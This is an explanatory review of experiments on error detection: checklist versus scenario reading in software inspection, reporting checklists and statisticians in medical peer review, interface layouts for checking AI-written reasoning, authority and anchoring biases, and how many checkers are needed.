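Step-by-step instructions have usually helped people find errors in software documents, but a plain list of things to look for made no difference in the two experiments that tested it directly. Reviewers of medical papers catch far more gaps when they use a tool that requires them to answer specific questions, but they also object to many adequate passages. Short courses for journal reviewers have had little lasting benefit. Changing the layout of AI-written reasoning improved checking in one experiment but not in another.

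### How reading techniques direct attention

Software engineers have compared several ways of reading a document for errors. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, describe the main ones:

- In unguided reading, inspectors get no advice and rely on their intuition and experience.
- In checklist-based reading, they answer yes-or-no questions as they go, such as whether every variable has a value before the program uses it.
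- In scenario-based reading, each inspector follows a procedure for finding certain information and checking it. Members of the same team usually follow different procedures.
- Perspective-based reading is a type of scenario-based reading in which each inspector takes the role of someone who has to work with the document, such as a tester.

Laitenberger and colleagues wrote procedures for two roles at Bosch Telecom, a German maker of telecommunications equipment. The code analyst draws a diagram of which functions use which others, then describes what each function does, starting with those that use no others, and compares the descriptions with the specification, much like the code readers in Basili and Selby's experiment. The tester draws the same diagram but invents inputs that would exercise every branch and loop, works out mentally what the code would do with them, and compares the results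 with the specification.

Both roles make inspectors produce something before they judge the code. Someone who has to write down what a function does may find it harder to assume that it does what its author intended. With a checklist, an inspector can answer "yes" to "Are all constants used correctly?" without working anything out, and nobody can tell afterwards how carefully they looked.

Laitenberger and colleagues list other weaknesses of checklists. Organisations usually base them on errors they have found before, so inspectors may overlook new kinds of error. Many checklists have too many questions and seldom explain how to answer them. They also require every inspector to check everything, which can overwhelm them with detail.

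### Scenarios against checklists

*Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) tested unguided, checklist and scenario-based reading with 48 graduate students in teams of three. The students checked two specifications, documents that describe what a program should do before anyone writes it. The specification for a car's cruise control contained 26 known errors and the one for a water-level monitoring system contained 42, none of them planted.

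The scenario teams found a larger share of the errors than the other teams. Students with a checklist did no better than those without one. Porter and Votta found the same pattern with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, in a replication also called *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

The researchers gave every reader, even the "unguided" ones, a classification of possible errors, which separated missing information from wrong or ambiguous information and divided each type further. The checklist turned this classification into detailed questions, and the scenarios turned parts of the checklist into procedures. The experiments therefore show that detailed questions added nothing to a general list of error types. A checklist might still help people who would otherwise have no list.

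The design also leaves some doubt about the effect of the scenarios. Each team checked two documents, and teams that used scenarios for the first had to use them again for the second. The researchers feared that people who had learned a scenario would keep using it even when told to read without one. As a result, some teams used only scenarios, and Porter and Votta acknowledge that they can't tell whether those teams were simply better.

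Other replications had mixed results. Laitenberger and colleagues cite five experiments, including these two, on scenarios built around types of error. Three found that scenarios helped, and two, both with students, did not. The pooled results of the five experiments favoured scenarios, but the size of the benefit was very uncertain. In another student experiment, Cheng and Jeffery organised the scenarios around a program's inputs, files and outputs, and unguided readers found more errors on average than those using the scenarios.

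The researchers whose replications failed blamed the participants' inexperience. In the two replications that found no advantage, they said, the students didn't know the subject and had to learn too many new things at once. Cheng and Jeffery thought differences in experience had distorted their comparison. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results. If scenarios only help people who know the subject and have had time to practise, they will be of little use to newcomers.

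### Sixty programmers at Bosch

Laitenberger and colleagues compared checklists with perspective-based reading on real program code. They ran the study three times, each time with 20 professional developers, as part of a training course. Every developer checked one program with a one-page checklist of 27 questions and another by perspective-based reading, in the role of analyst or tester. Half of the groups used the checklist first. The programs had 375 to 915 lines and 8 to 16 known errors, most of which the program's author or another experienced developer had seeded. The developers had no time limit.

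The researchers then paired the developers and counted the errors that at least one member of each pair had found. The pairs found 58% to 78% of the errors on average, depending on the run and the technique. In every run, pairs using perspective-based reading found more on average. The differences below are approximate because they come from the reported effect sizes.

| | Extra errors found with perspectives | Minutes per reader, checklist | Minutes per reader, perspectives |
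|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 13 percentage points | 115 | 146 |
| Second run | 9 percentage points | 119 | 133 |
| Third run | 15 percentage points | 168 | 151 |

The advantage was statistically significant in the first and third runs, by a fairly lenient standard, and in an analysis that combined all three. Extra reading time may explain part of the advantage in the first run, when developers spent half an hour longer when using perspectives, but it can't explain the advantage in the third, when they tended to spend less time. Overall, pairs using perspectives needed less reading time per error found.

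The study had no unguided group, so it doesn't show whether a checklist is better than nothing. The researchers also didn't report false alarms, which Porter and Votta didn't measure either. Inspectors who follow detailed procedures may also raise more mistaken objections, which take time to dismiss.

Laitenberger and colleagues asked the 60 developers which technique was easiest to use for finding errors. Of these, 34 chose the checklist, 13 chose their everyday method and only 11 chose the perspectives, the more effective technique. A company that let its programmers choose would probably end up using checklists.

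### What specialised readers miss

Part of the benefit may come from dividing the work, since an analyst and a tester look for different things and two readers with the same checklist don't. Laitenberger and colleagues use a simple model to show when this division helps.

Suppose half of the errors are of a kind that the analyst looks for, and the other half are of a kind that the tester looks for. Each reader catches a high share, h, of the errors in their own half and a low share, l, of those in the other half. If the two work independently, the chance that at least one of them catches a given error is:

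pair's catch rate = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − l)

Readers with a checklist divide their attention evenly. In the table, they each catch 50% of all errors.

| | Own half (h) | Other half (l) | One reader, all errors | Pair, all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Mild specialisation | 80% | 46% | 63% | 89% |
| Strong specialisation | 80% | 12% | 46% | 82% |
| Weak procedure | 60% | 10% | 35% | 64% |

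With strong specialisation, the pair beats the checklist pair even though each member does slightly worse than a checklist reader. So a technique that works for teams can be a bad choice for someone checking alone, unless they reread the text in the other role. In the last row, the procedure distracts readers from the other half of the errors without helping them much with their own half, so even the pair does worse.

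The Bosch data show no sign of such a blind spot. Together, the pairs using perspectives found every known error in three of the six programs and all but one in each of the other three. The three errors they missed had no obvious pattern. However, the inspectors' instructions were to compare the whole program with its specification, which covers more than a list of specific faults would. The set of known errors also can't include any that nobody noticed.

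### Checklists and statisticians for scientific papers

*Statistical reviewers improve reporting in biomedical articles* (2007) describes a trial of similar help for reviewers at *Medicina Clínica*, a medical journal in Barcelona. The researchers randomly assigned 129 manuscripts to four groups: an additional reviewer who was an expert in statistics, a suggestion that the usual reviewers consult a reporting checklist such as CONSORT, both, or neither. Two people who did not know the assignments rated each manuscript before and after review.

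Adding a statistician improved the manuscripts by 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). For comparison, manuscripts the journal later rejected had started out 15 points below those it accepted. Suggesting a checklist made a difference of only 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

These points come from the 34-item scale, which, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, rates how fully and clearly a paper describes the research, not how good the research is. They therefore don't measure how many errors reviewers caught. A reviewer who discovers that the whole study is misconceived may not raise the score, but a statistician who gets the authors to explain their sample size does.

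The same review pools two trials of adding a statistical reviewer and finds a moderate benefit of 0.58 standard deviations, with a wide confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.98. Both trials took place at *Medicina Clínica*, so the result might differ at other journals. A statistician brings knowledge the other reviewers may lack and is also an extra reader, and the trials don't separate these two effects.

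Training looks less promising. The review finds no improvement in the quality of reviewers' reports across five comparisons. One is the *BMJ* trial, in which trained reviewers found more errors, but their advantage was doubtful by the third paper. The others tested a workshop or feedback from editors at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Most of these studies were small and relied on editors' ratings, which may not reflect how many errors a reviewer finds.

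### A tool that asks about every item

Reviewers at the Barcelona journal could ignore the suggested checklist. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested COBPeer, an online tool in which reviewers must answer every question. It covers eight parts of the CONSORT checklist, including how the researchers assigned patients to groups and what harms they observed. For each part, the reviewer ticks off the specific details the paper should report. The reviewer also compares the paper's main outcome with the one the researchers registered in advance, because some researchers change it after seeing the results.

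The participants were 119 junior researchers, mostly doctors, who had never reviewed a trial report. Each completed an online training module and then used the tool on one manuscript, which they were told to do in no more than 30 minutes. Chauvin and colleagues compared the participants' answers with the reports the journals' reviewers had already written on the same manuscripts. Pairs of experienced researchers made the answer key.

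On the eight CONSORT parts, the novices caught 86% of the gaps and the journals' reviewers caught 20%. But the novices also raised false alarms on 39% of the adequate passages, compared with 23% for the reviewers (specificities of 61% and 77%). The table shows some of the individual items, and the last row also covers changes to the main outcome.

| | Novices with tool: gaps caught | Novices with tool: false alarms | Usual reviewers: gaps caught | Usual reviewers: false alarms |
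|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 89% | 5% | 11% | 12% |
| Random assignment | 76% | 15% | 34% | 23% |
| Flow of patients through the trial | 92% | 79% | 18% | 21% |
| Harms | 97% | 92% | 10% | 25% |
| All nine items | 84% | 37% | 19% | 20% |

The novices caught more gaps partly because they were better at telling passages with a gap from passages without one, not only because they objected more readily. Across all nine items, d′, which measures this ability, is about 1.3 for the novices and roughly zero for the usual reviewers, who were no more likely to complain about a passage with a gap than about one without. Results differed greatly between items, however. The novices could tell whether a paper gave a registration number, but they objected to almost every paper's account of harms, whether or not it was adequate.

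This may reflect different standards more than mistakes. Under the tool's rules, an item is incomplete if a single detail is missing. The experts who made the answer key counted only gaps that would hinder someone combining the trial with others in a later review, so many of the "false alarms" may be real but minor omissions. When Chauvin and colleagues asked the experts to recheck all 372 passages that either group had wrongly flagged, the experts changed their minds about only eight.

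Some novices also misunderstood the questions. In the training module, they assessed every detail correctly in all the exercises on registration, but in only 41% of those on harms and 32% of those on patient flow. Nobody had to reach a minimum score to take part, so a journal could probably reduce false alarms by setting one.

On average, a novice with the tool would have given an author about three justified objections and two unjustified ones. The journals' reviewers together raised 0.7 justified objections and 1.1 unjustified ones per paper. The extra false alarms seem acceptable here, because an author can deal with most of them by adding a sentence. They would be a bigger problem if gaps were rarer. In these papers, 39% of the items had a gap, and 59% of the novices' flags were right. If only 10% had a gap and the novices' error rates stayed the same, about 20% of their flags would be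 right.

The comparison also favours the tool in some ways. The novices had one task and knew they were in a study, while the usual reviewers had to judge the whole paper and nobody had specifically asked them to check these items. The study therefore shows what happens when someone has to answer these questions, not whether novices answer them better than experienced reviewers. But the usual reviewers had an advantage in numbers, with an average of 2.5 per manuscript compared with one novice.

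None of the nine items in COBPeer covers whether the results support the conclusion. A reviewer could therefore complete them all without noticing the flaw that 68% of reviewers missed in the fictitious propranolol paper. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that junior researchers use the tool to check the reporting before experienced reviewers read the paper, so that the experienced reviewers can concentrate on questions that need expertise. This would reduce the risk that a checklist distracts reviewers from other problems, as long as the experienced reviewers don't take a completed checklist as a sign that the paper is sound.

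### Changing the layout of AI-written reasoning

Another approach is to change how the text is presented instead of the checker's instructions. AI models usually present their reasoning as a long block of prose, in which a reader has to keep track of numbers and compare each step with the question. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other layouts make errors easier to find.

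They used arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, with solutions of four to seven steps. The wrong solutions each contained a seeded error of one of nine kinds, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step, a number copied incorrectly from the question or a faulty conversion between units. An AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, helped turn every solution into four formats:

- plain text, with all the steps visible at once;
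- interactive text, which shows one step at a time;
- a series of lines resembling program code, which the reader can step through;
- a diagram in which boxes contain the numbers and arrows show how each one leads to the next.

The three interactive formats also put the question beside the solution, summarised its key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour.

The researchers randomly assigned each of 125 university students to one format. The students judged ten solutions each with no time limit, and had to name the faulty step in any solution they rejected.

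| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats produced significantly more correct verdicts than plain text, but they did not differ reliably from one another. The differences in time between formats could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues report identical overall test results for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is almost certainly a mistake for at least two of the three, so the separate comparisons between formats are a better guide.

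A larger problem is that nine of each student's ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything without reading it would have been right 90% of the time, more than the average for any format. Zhou and colleagues chose this mix to include all nine kinds of error without tiring the students. They show results for the correct solutions in a chart but don't state a false-alarm rate. Any such rate would be imprecise, because each format had only about 31 students and each student saw one correct solution.

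The verdicts still put limits on the catch rate. Students with plain text averaged 7.35 correct verdicts out of ten. If they all accepted the one correct solution, they caught an average of 6.35 of the nine wrong ones, or 71%. If they all rejected it, they caught 7.35, or 82%. The same calculation gives 84% to 95% for students with the diagram, so they caught a larger share of the wrong solutions, whatever either group's false-alarm rate was.

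The results for faulty steps suggest that the interactive formats helped students see the errors, and that the diagram did not just make them more suspicious. A student who rejected a solution on a hunch would still have had to pick the right step out of four to seven. We don't know how many correct solutions students would reject in ordinary use.

It is also unclear which feature helped, because the interactive formats shared so many. The summary of the question may have been important, since it let students check the numbers without rereading the problem. In this experiment, the errors were in the solution steps, so the summary was presumably right. But in practice, an AI system that misreads a question might repeat the mistake in its summary, and a checker who relied on the summary would miss it.

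The problems were also far easier than anything the students studied, so the students could solve each one themselves and compare answers. That is impossible for someone checking reasoning at the limit of their ability.

### When a clearer text did not help

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) used problems from the same collection but got a less encouraging result. An AI model, Llama 3.3, wrote solutions as self-contained steps. Each step listed its goal, the facts it relied on and its result, and readers could click to see which earlier steps it used. This format was meant to let people check one step at a time without remembering the rest.

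Eighty people recruited online each judged two correct and two wrong solutions, in either this format or ordinary step-by-step text. The model had made the errors itself. People who read the structured solutions found the system more useful and easier to use, but they gave correct verdicts 62% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary text. The difference was not statistically significant, so the structure may have had no effect or even done some harm.

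Catch rates were low in both groups. Of the 37 people with structured solutions, 13 recognised at least one of the two wrong answers, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. Given the overall accuracy, this means people caught between 24% and 35% of the wrong answers in the structured format and between 36% and 56% in the ordinary one. But the two groups read different solutions, and the errors in the structured ones may have been harder to spot.

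Length is a likely reason the structure did not help. When Schröppel tested the two ways of writing on a large set of problems, the structured solutions were about three times as long. Some of the extra length was hidden formatting, but every step also had to repeat information from earlier ones, which saved readers from remembering it but gave them more to read. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, kept the content of the solutions the same and changed how they displayed it.

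The experiments also differed in where their errors came from. Zhou and colleagues planted errors, whereas Schröppel used errors made by a model that solves about 95% of these problems, and those may be subtler. Students in the first experiment also saw wrong solutions nine times out of ten, which could have made them more suspicious than people who saw equal numbers of right and wrong ones.

Schröppel's results are also a reason not to judge a format by whether people say they like it. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on such ratings to evaluate ReasonDiag, a system for helping people find errors in much longer AI reasoning. ReasonDiag maps the steps, marks suspicious ones in red and shows which later steps depend on them. In one case, a mathematics student used it to trace the wrong final answer of a 97-step solution back to a subtraction in which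 the AI had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

In Chen and colleagues' study, sixteen users rated the system 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating faulty steps. But the study had no comparison group reading plain text and did not report how many errors the users found. The ratings show that the users felt helped, as Schröppel's participants did.

The researchers did measure the automatic part of the system, using 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 pieces of AI reasoning. It flagged 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were right. The low accuracy of its flags is partly deliberate, because the system flags a factual claim when it finds no evidence either way, and a logical step when it depends on any unstated assumption. People routinely leave out such assumptions, as mathematicians do in proofs, so a strict test will reject many steps that a knowledgeable reader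 would accept.

Users therefore have to dismiss about two false alarms for every real error. They also have to find the remaining 20% of errors among the unmarked steps, which they have the least reason to read.

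## How far do expectations and other people's opinions sway checkers?

In one experiment, journal reviewers reported about half as many errors in a paper with a positive result as in the same paper with a negative one. In another, a famous author's name made mathematicians more confident in informal arguments but not in formal proofs. Programmers who started from an AI system's review found no more planted faults than those who started without one, although the AI had pointed out about two in five of the faults.

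Some of this influence is reasonable, since an expert is more likely to be right than a beginner, and an earlier reviewer may have noticed something real. But people ask for a check to learn something new, and they learn less than they seem to from a verdict based partly on the author's reputation or another reviewer's opinion.

### A welcome conclusion

In 2008 and 2009, Emerson and colleagues submitted a made-up report of a randomised trial, with errors planted in it, to two orthopaedic journals. One version reported that the treatments differed and the other that they did not. The two were otherwise identical. EASE gives the number of reviewers as 210, and Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* gives the main results:

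| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors reported per reviewer | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for the methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |

Reviewers were also more likely to recommend the positive version for publication.

A reviewer who expects a treatment to work may take a negative result as a sign that something went wrong in the trial, which is a sensible reason to look harder. It doesn't justify a lower score for the methods, which both versions described in the same words, or a less careful check of the positive version, which contained the same errors.

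Reviewers may have read the positive version less carefully, or they may have been more willing to criticise the other one. A false-alarm rate for each version would help distinguish these explanations.

The effect may be smaller elsewhere. Discover reports that a later test, at a 2015 conference, found a smaller effect than the few earlier experiments of this kind generally had. But the people at that conference may have been unusually aware of the problem.

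Data on real submissions are less clear. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* reports that manuscripts with positive results had 1.3 times the odds of publication after adjustment for study quality and type. The confidence interval runs from 0.87 to 1.96, so there could be no true difference or almost a doubling of the odds. These figures also measure publication, which depends on editors as well as reviewers.

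### A famous name

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, tested whether knowing who wrote a mathematical argument affects how persuasive it is. Research mathematicians read three short arguments online and rated how far each one persuaded them, from 0 to 100. The website randomly named or omitted the source of each argument.

Two of the arguments were informal. In one, Timothy Gowers argues that the decimal digits of π must contain a million sevens in a row because they seem to behave like random digits. In the other, J. E. Littlewood offers a picture as the only proof a theorem needs. The third was a formal proof, taken from a textbook in two of the experiments and from the mathematician George Pólya in the other. The table shows average ratings without and with the name.

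| Argument | First experiment (190 mathematicians) | Second experiment (71) | Third experiment (214) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of π (Gowers) | 36 → 46 | 28 → 40 | 24 → 36 |
| Picture (Littlewood) | 36 → 53 | 40 → 64 | 36 → 48 |
| Formal proof (textbook) | 82 → 80 | | 90 → 84 |
| Formal proof (Pólya) | | 79 → 79 | |

The names raised the ratings of both informal arguments every time, but did not reliably change the ratings of the formal proofs. The names still had an effect in the third experiment, where people were told to consider only the information in the argument.

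Inglis and Mejia-Ramos propose that a name matters only if the reader still has doubts after reading the argument. The results for 194 undergraduates fit this. Littlewood's name did not raise their ratings of the picture, and many of those who left comments wrote that a picture is not a proof, so they had already made up their minds.

If this is right, an author's name should matter most for long or difficult proofs, which a referee may not be able to check completely. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos make this prediction but did not test it. Both of their formal proofs were correct, so the experiments measured confidence, not how often people catch errors. A better test of error-catching would put a famous name on a flawed proof and count how many mathematicians still rejected it.

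One participant explained that a reputable mathematician would presumably mention any evidence against the claim. That is a fair reason to believe a claim, but if a referee's favourable report rests partly on the author's reputation, an editor who already knows that reputation may count the same evidence twice.

### Colleagues, students and AI systems

What readers expect from a text can also depend on who they think wrote it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021), nine mathematicians read three short proofs with small omissions, such as an undefined variable. The interviewers first said that a colleague had presented each proof in a lecture, and later showed the same text again and said that a student had written it.

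Most of the mathematicians accepted the proofs when they came from a colleague but were more critical when the same proofs were presented as student work. One admitted assuming the colleague's version would be "correct and good". Several defended the colleague's omissions, saying that a gap in a lecture gives students something to work out for themselves.

This last reason concerns how much an author has to explain, as the disagreement over "The Gap" did, and has little to do with finding errors. The order of the interviews may also have contributed, because the colleague's version always came first, and people may become more critical when someone shows them a text again and asks whether it is correct.

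A respected author can also make readers more careful before they object. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos note that several of the mathematicians Weber interviewed thought they might spend longer checking their objection before rejecting a step in an expert's proof than in a student's. This would reduce false alarms on experts' proofs but might also let some real errors through.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with AI as the supposed author. The researchers asked 32 software professionals to review four short files of code, all written by people. In some files, a label attributed certain passages to a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage carried the label for some participants but not for others.

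People spent more time looking at labelled passages, up to 60% more for the more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which Khojah and colleagues use as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. People may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with its prompt, which 14 participants used in their reviews. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether anyone found them, so we don't know whether looking longer helped people find more faults.

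### One's own writing

Many people feel that they are bad at proofreading their own work. In *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, Daneman and Stainton (1993) tested whether this is true. Unlike other readers, an author has seen the text before and knows what it is supposed to mean.

Writers probably miss errors in their own text because they already know what they meant. If readers infer what a writer meant, as Huang and Staub suggest, writers need the words on the page least when the text is their own. They can read the sentence they intended to write and not notice a missing word. Having seen the text before is unlikely to be the cause, since familiarity helped people find misspellings in the experiments in *Proofreading familiar text*.

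To separate the effects of familiarity and authorship, an experimenter needs three kinds of text: the reader's own, someone else's that the reader has already studied, and someone else's that is new. People should do badly on both of the texts they know if familiarity is the problem, but only on their own if authorship is.

Authors who put a text aside for a few weeks become less familiar with it, but they may still remember what they meant to say. Another reader can catch the errors they miss because of this, even after seeing several drafts.

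### Another reviewer's comment

Code reviewers can usually see one another's comments immediately, while journal referees normally write their first reports separately. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested whether an existing comment draws reviewers towards one kind of bug and away from others.

Researchers randomly assigned 85 developers to review a short program with or without a comment from an earlier reviewer. Each program contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. The comment correctly pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type. The researchers counted how many developers found the second bug of that type and how many found the bug of the other type.

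In the first program, the comment was about a bug that causes a crash when a needed value is missing. In the second, it was about a bug that produces a wrong result in an unusual case.

| | Saw a comment | Saw no comment |
|---|---|---|
| First program: same type as the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First program: other type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second program: same type as the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
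| Second program: other type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Reviewers seldom look for that bug, because they assume that another part of the program has already checked the values. The comment reminded them that it hadn't. Reviewers already look for wrong results in unusual cases, so a reminder may have added little.

Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments are useful reminders and that nothing in their data justifies hiding them. The evidence that comments help is strong, at least for one kind of bug, but the evidence that they do no harm is much weaker. Across both programs, 63% of the developers who saw a comment found the other type of bug, compared with 71% of those who saw none. With so few people, the true effect could be anything from a fall of nearly 30 percentage points to a rise of about 10.

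Developers also misjudged how much the comment had affected them. Of those who saw the comment on the second program and found the matching bug, half said it had influenced them extremely, although the comment made no reliable difference to how many people found that bug.

### Starting from an AI's review

An AI system's review contains many comments at once, so it could direct a reader's attention much more than a single remark. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran an experiment with 29 developers, who wrote 72 reviews of small programs containing planted faults. These ranged from duplicated code to errors of logic. Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition:

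- with no help;
- starting from a review by ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, which they could edit, cut or add to;
- starting from a review that pointed out every planted fault. The researchers had written it themselves but said that it was automatic.

| | No help | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Of these, kept from the review supplied | | 7.1 | 4.0 |
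| Planted faults found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Developers who were given ChatGPT's reviews did no better than developers without help, even though the reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average. If they had kept these and found half of the rest on their own, they would have reached about 71%. Tufano and colleagues think the AI's review biased the developers, so that they concentrated on the lines it mentioned and hardly searched elsewhere.

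Overlap could explain some of the shortfall. If ChatGPT mostly pointed out faults that people would have noticed anyway, its review would add little even for a developer who searched just as hard. But developers with ChatGPT's review also added fewer issues of their own, about 4.7 compared with the 7.7 that unaided developers reported. Their reviews listed more issues but together covered fewer different lines of code, 371 compared with 484.

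These figures are consistent with people searching less, but they don't prove it. Developers who keep the same AI comments will automatically comment on the same lines, and some of the issues they would have found themselves were already on the AI's list. The experiment was also small, and after adjustment for experience and the program reviewed, its results are compatible with ChatGPT's review having halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted fault.

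The extra issues in the AI-assisted reviews were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted faults an average of 2.2 and the extra issues from ChatGPT an average of 1.6. Neither kind of automatic review made developers more confident or saved them time. Even with the complete review, developers had to spend time understanding each comment and checking it against the code.

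GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would probably find more of the faults, but a reader who checks only the passages the AI flags would still miss any faults it overlooked. The experiment also doesn't show how people treat AI comments that are wrong. To find out, researchers have to plant false comments, much as one experiment planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos.

Studies of companies and open-source projects suggest that programmers don't do everything an AI reviewer tells them. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that programmers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those made by people. At a company studied in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers acted on 73.8% of an AI tool's comments, but the average time to complete a review rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to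 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced the tool.

Neither study shows whether people missed more errors in places where the AI had made no comment. A programmer can reject most of an AI's suggestions and still look for errors mainly where the AI commented.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports an experiment at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The organisers randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to a strict policy on AI use and 912 to a more permissive one, then compared reviews of the same papers under the two policies. This is a good way to measure the effect of a policy, but it can't isolate the effect of reading an AI's opinion first, because reviewers under the permissive policy could choose whether and when to consult an AI.

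*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) lists controlled studies of automation bias, the habit of trusting automated output too readily, among the research that reviewers of AI-written code still need.

### When first impressions did not stick

Anchoring originally meant starting from a first estimate and adjusting it too little. It could explain why scientific reviewers seldom change their scores after authors answer their criticisms. At one AI conference in 2016, fewer than 10% of scores changed.

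Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested whether reviewers' first scores anchor their revised ones. They had 108 computer science researchers each review a fake paper whose main results were in an animated chart. One group first saw only a frozen frame, in which the new method raised users' ratings from 2.21 to 2.23 on a five-point scale. After this group had scored the paper, the experimenters blamed the frozen chart on a technical error, showed the group the full animation, in which the ratings reached 2.63, and let them revise their scores. The other group saw the animation from the start.

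Reviewers who saw the frozen chart gave lower scores at first. When Liu and colleagues compared random pairs of reviewers, one from each group, the one who had seen the animation gave the paper's evaluation the higher score 64% of the time. After the revision this fell to 49%, so the reviewers who had started with a lower opinion ended up giving about the same scores as the others.

However, the test was fairly easy. The correction was clear, and nobody had a mistake to defend. In real peer review, authors' replies are often open to dispute, and a reviewer may have to admit misreading the paper.

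Results on other people's opinions are mixed. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from invented reviewers. They also cite a randomised trial at ICML that looked for herding in reviewers' discussions and found none. A score without reasons gives a reader nothing to check, so people may treat it differently from an argument in a discussion. Without knowing how good the paper was, we can't tell whether changing their scores made the 47% more or less accurate.

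### Judging first and comparing later

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own. They did not test this order, but it fits most of the evidence. Checkers who first have to write down a verdict and a list of errors must search the whole text, including the parts the AI ignored. They can then read the AI's comments and add anything they missed, so they still get the kind of reminder that helped Spadini's developers. The experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that people who commit to a first opinion can still change it when they see good evidence.

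The main drawback is duplicated work. Spadini and colleagues also point out that visible comments help team members learn from one another and keep track of the code. For a minor change, those benefits may matter more than an independent opinion. The extra reading is easier to justify when a missed error would have serious consequences, especially as developers in Tufano's study saved no time by starting from the AI's review.

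A journal can hide authors' names from reviewers, although reviewers sometimes guess them. It could also ask reviewers to score a study's methods before they see its results, which would have prevented the difference in methods scores that Emerson and colleagues found. A mathematician has to know what a proof is meant to prove in order to check it, but doesn't need to know who wrote it.

Withholding the AI's comments may become harder as people come to value them more. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that in a survey with 5,834 responses about AAAI's 2026 conference, people preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. An organisation can measure what the AI contributes by recording a checker's list of errors before and after they read its review. Real errors that appear only on the second list are gains, and correct objections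 dropped from the first are losses.

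## Does adding more checkers help?

A second checker usually finds errors that the first one missed, but groups find fewer errors than they would if each member missed errors by chance. In a spreadsheet experiment, people working alone found 63% of the errors and groups of three found 83%. In an 18-month experiment with professional programmers, two reviewers found more errors than one, but four reviewers found no more errors than two did. Some errors are hard for almost everyone to find, and the standard method for estimating how many errors remain tends to leave these out.

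### What independent checkers should find

The formula for a pair of readers, such as an analyst and a tester at Bosch, extends to groups of any size. If each checker has the same chance, p, of catching any given error, whatever the others find, then all n checkers miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them catches it is:

group's catch rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each checker catches half of the errors, three should catch 88% and five should catch 97%. A few mediocre checkers would then be as good as one excellent checker.

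Panko (1999) tested this prediction in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*. Sixty undergraduates studying information systems looked for eight seeded errors in a spreadsheet, first alone and then in twenty groups of three. Individuals caught 63% of the errors, so the formula predicts 1 − 0.37³, or about 95%, for three people, but the groups caught 83%. The formula also overestimates the result for Johnson and Tjahjono's code inspectors, who found 23% of the errors alone and 44% in groups of three, compared with a predicted 54%.

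Differences in difficulty are enough to explain the gap in the spreadsheet experiment. Suppose each checker catches half of the errors 96% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The average is still 63%. Three independent checkers would catch nearly all of the easy errors but only 66% of the hard ones, or 83% overall.

Other mixtures fit just as well. The table compares three, and the last column shows what each would mean for a group of ten.

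| Assumed difficulty of the errors | One checker | Three checkers | Ten checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each checker has a 63% chance with every error | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 96% chance with half of the errors, 30% with the rest | 63% | 83% | 99% |
| 75% chance with 84% of the errors, none with the rest | 63% | 83% | 84% |

Both of the lower rows match the experiment, but in one of them ten checkers find nearly all the errors, and in the other no one like these students can find the last sixth. The groups' results show that such people can find at least 83% of errors like these, but give very little evidence about whether they can find the rest.

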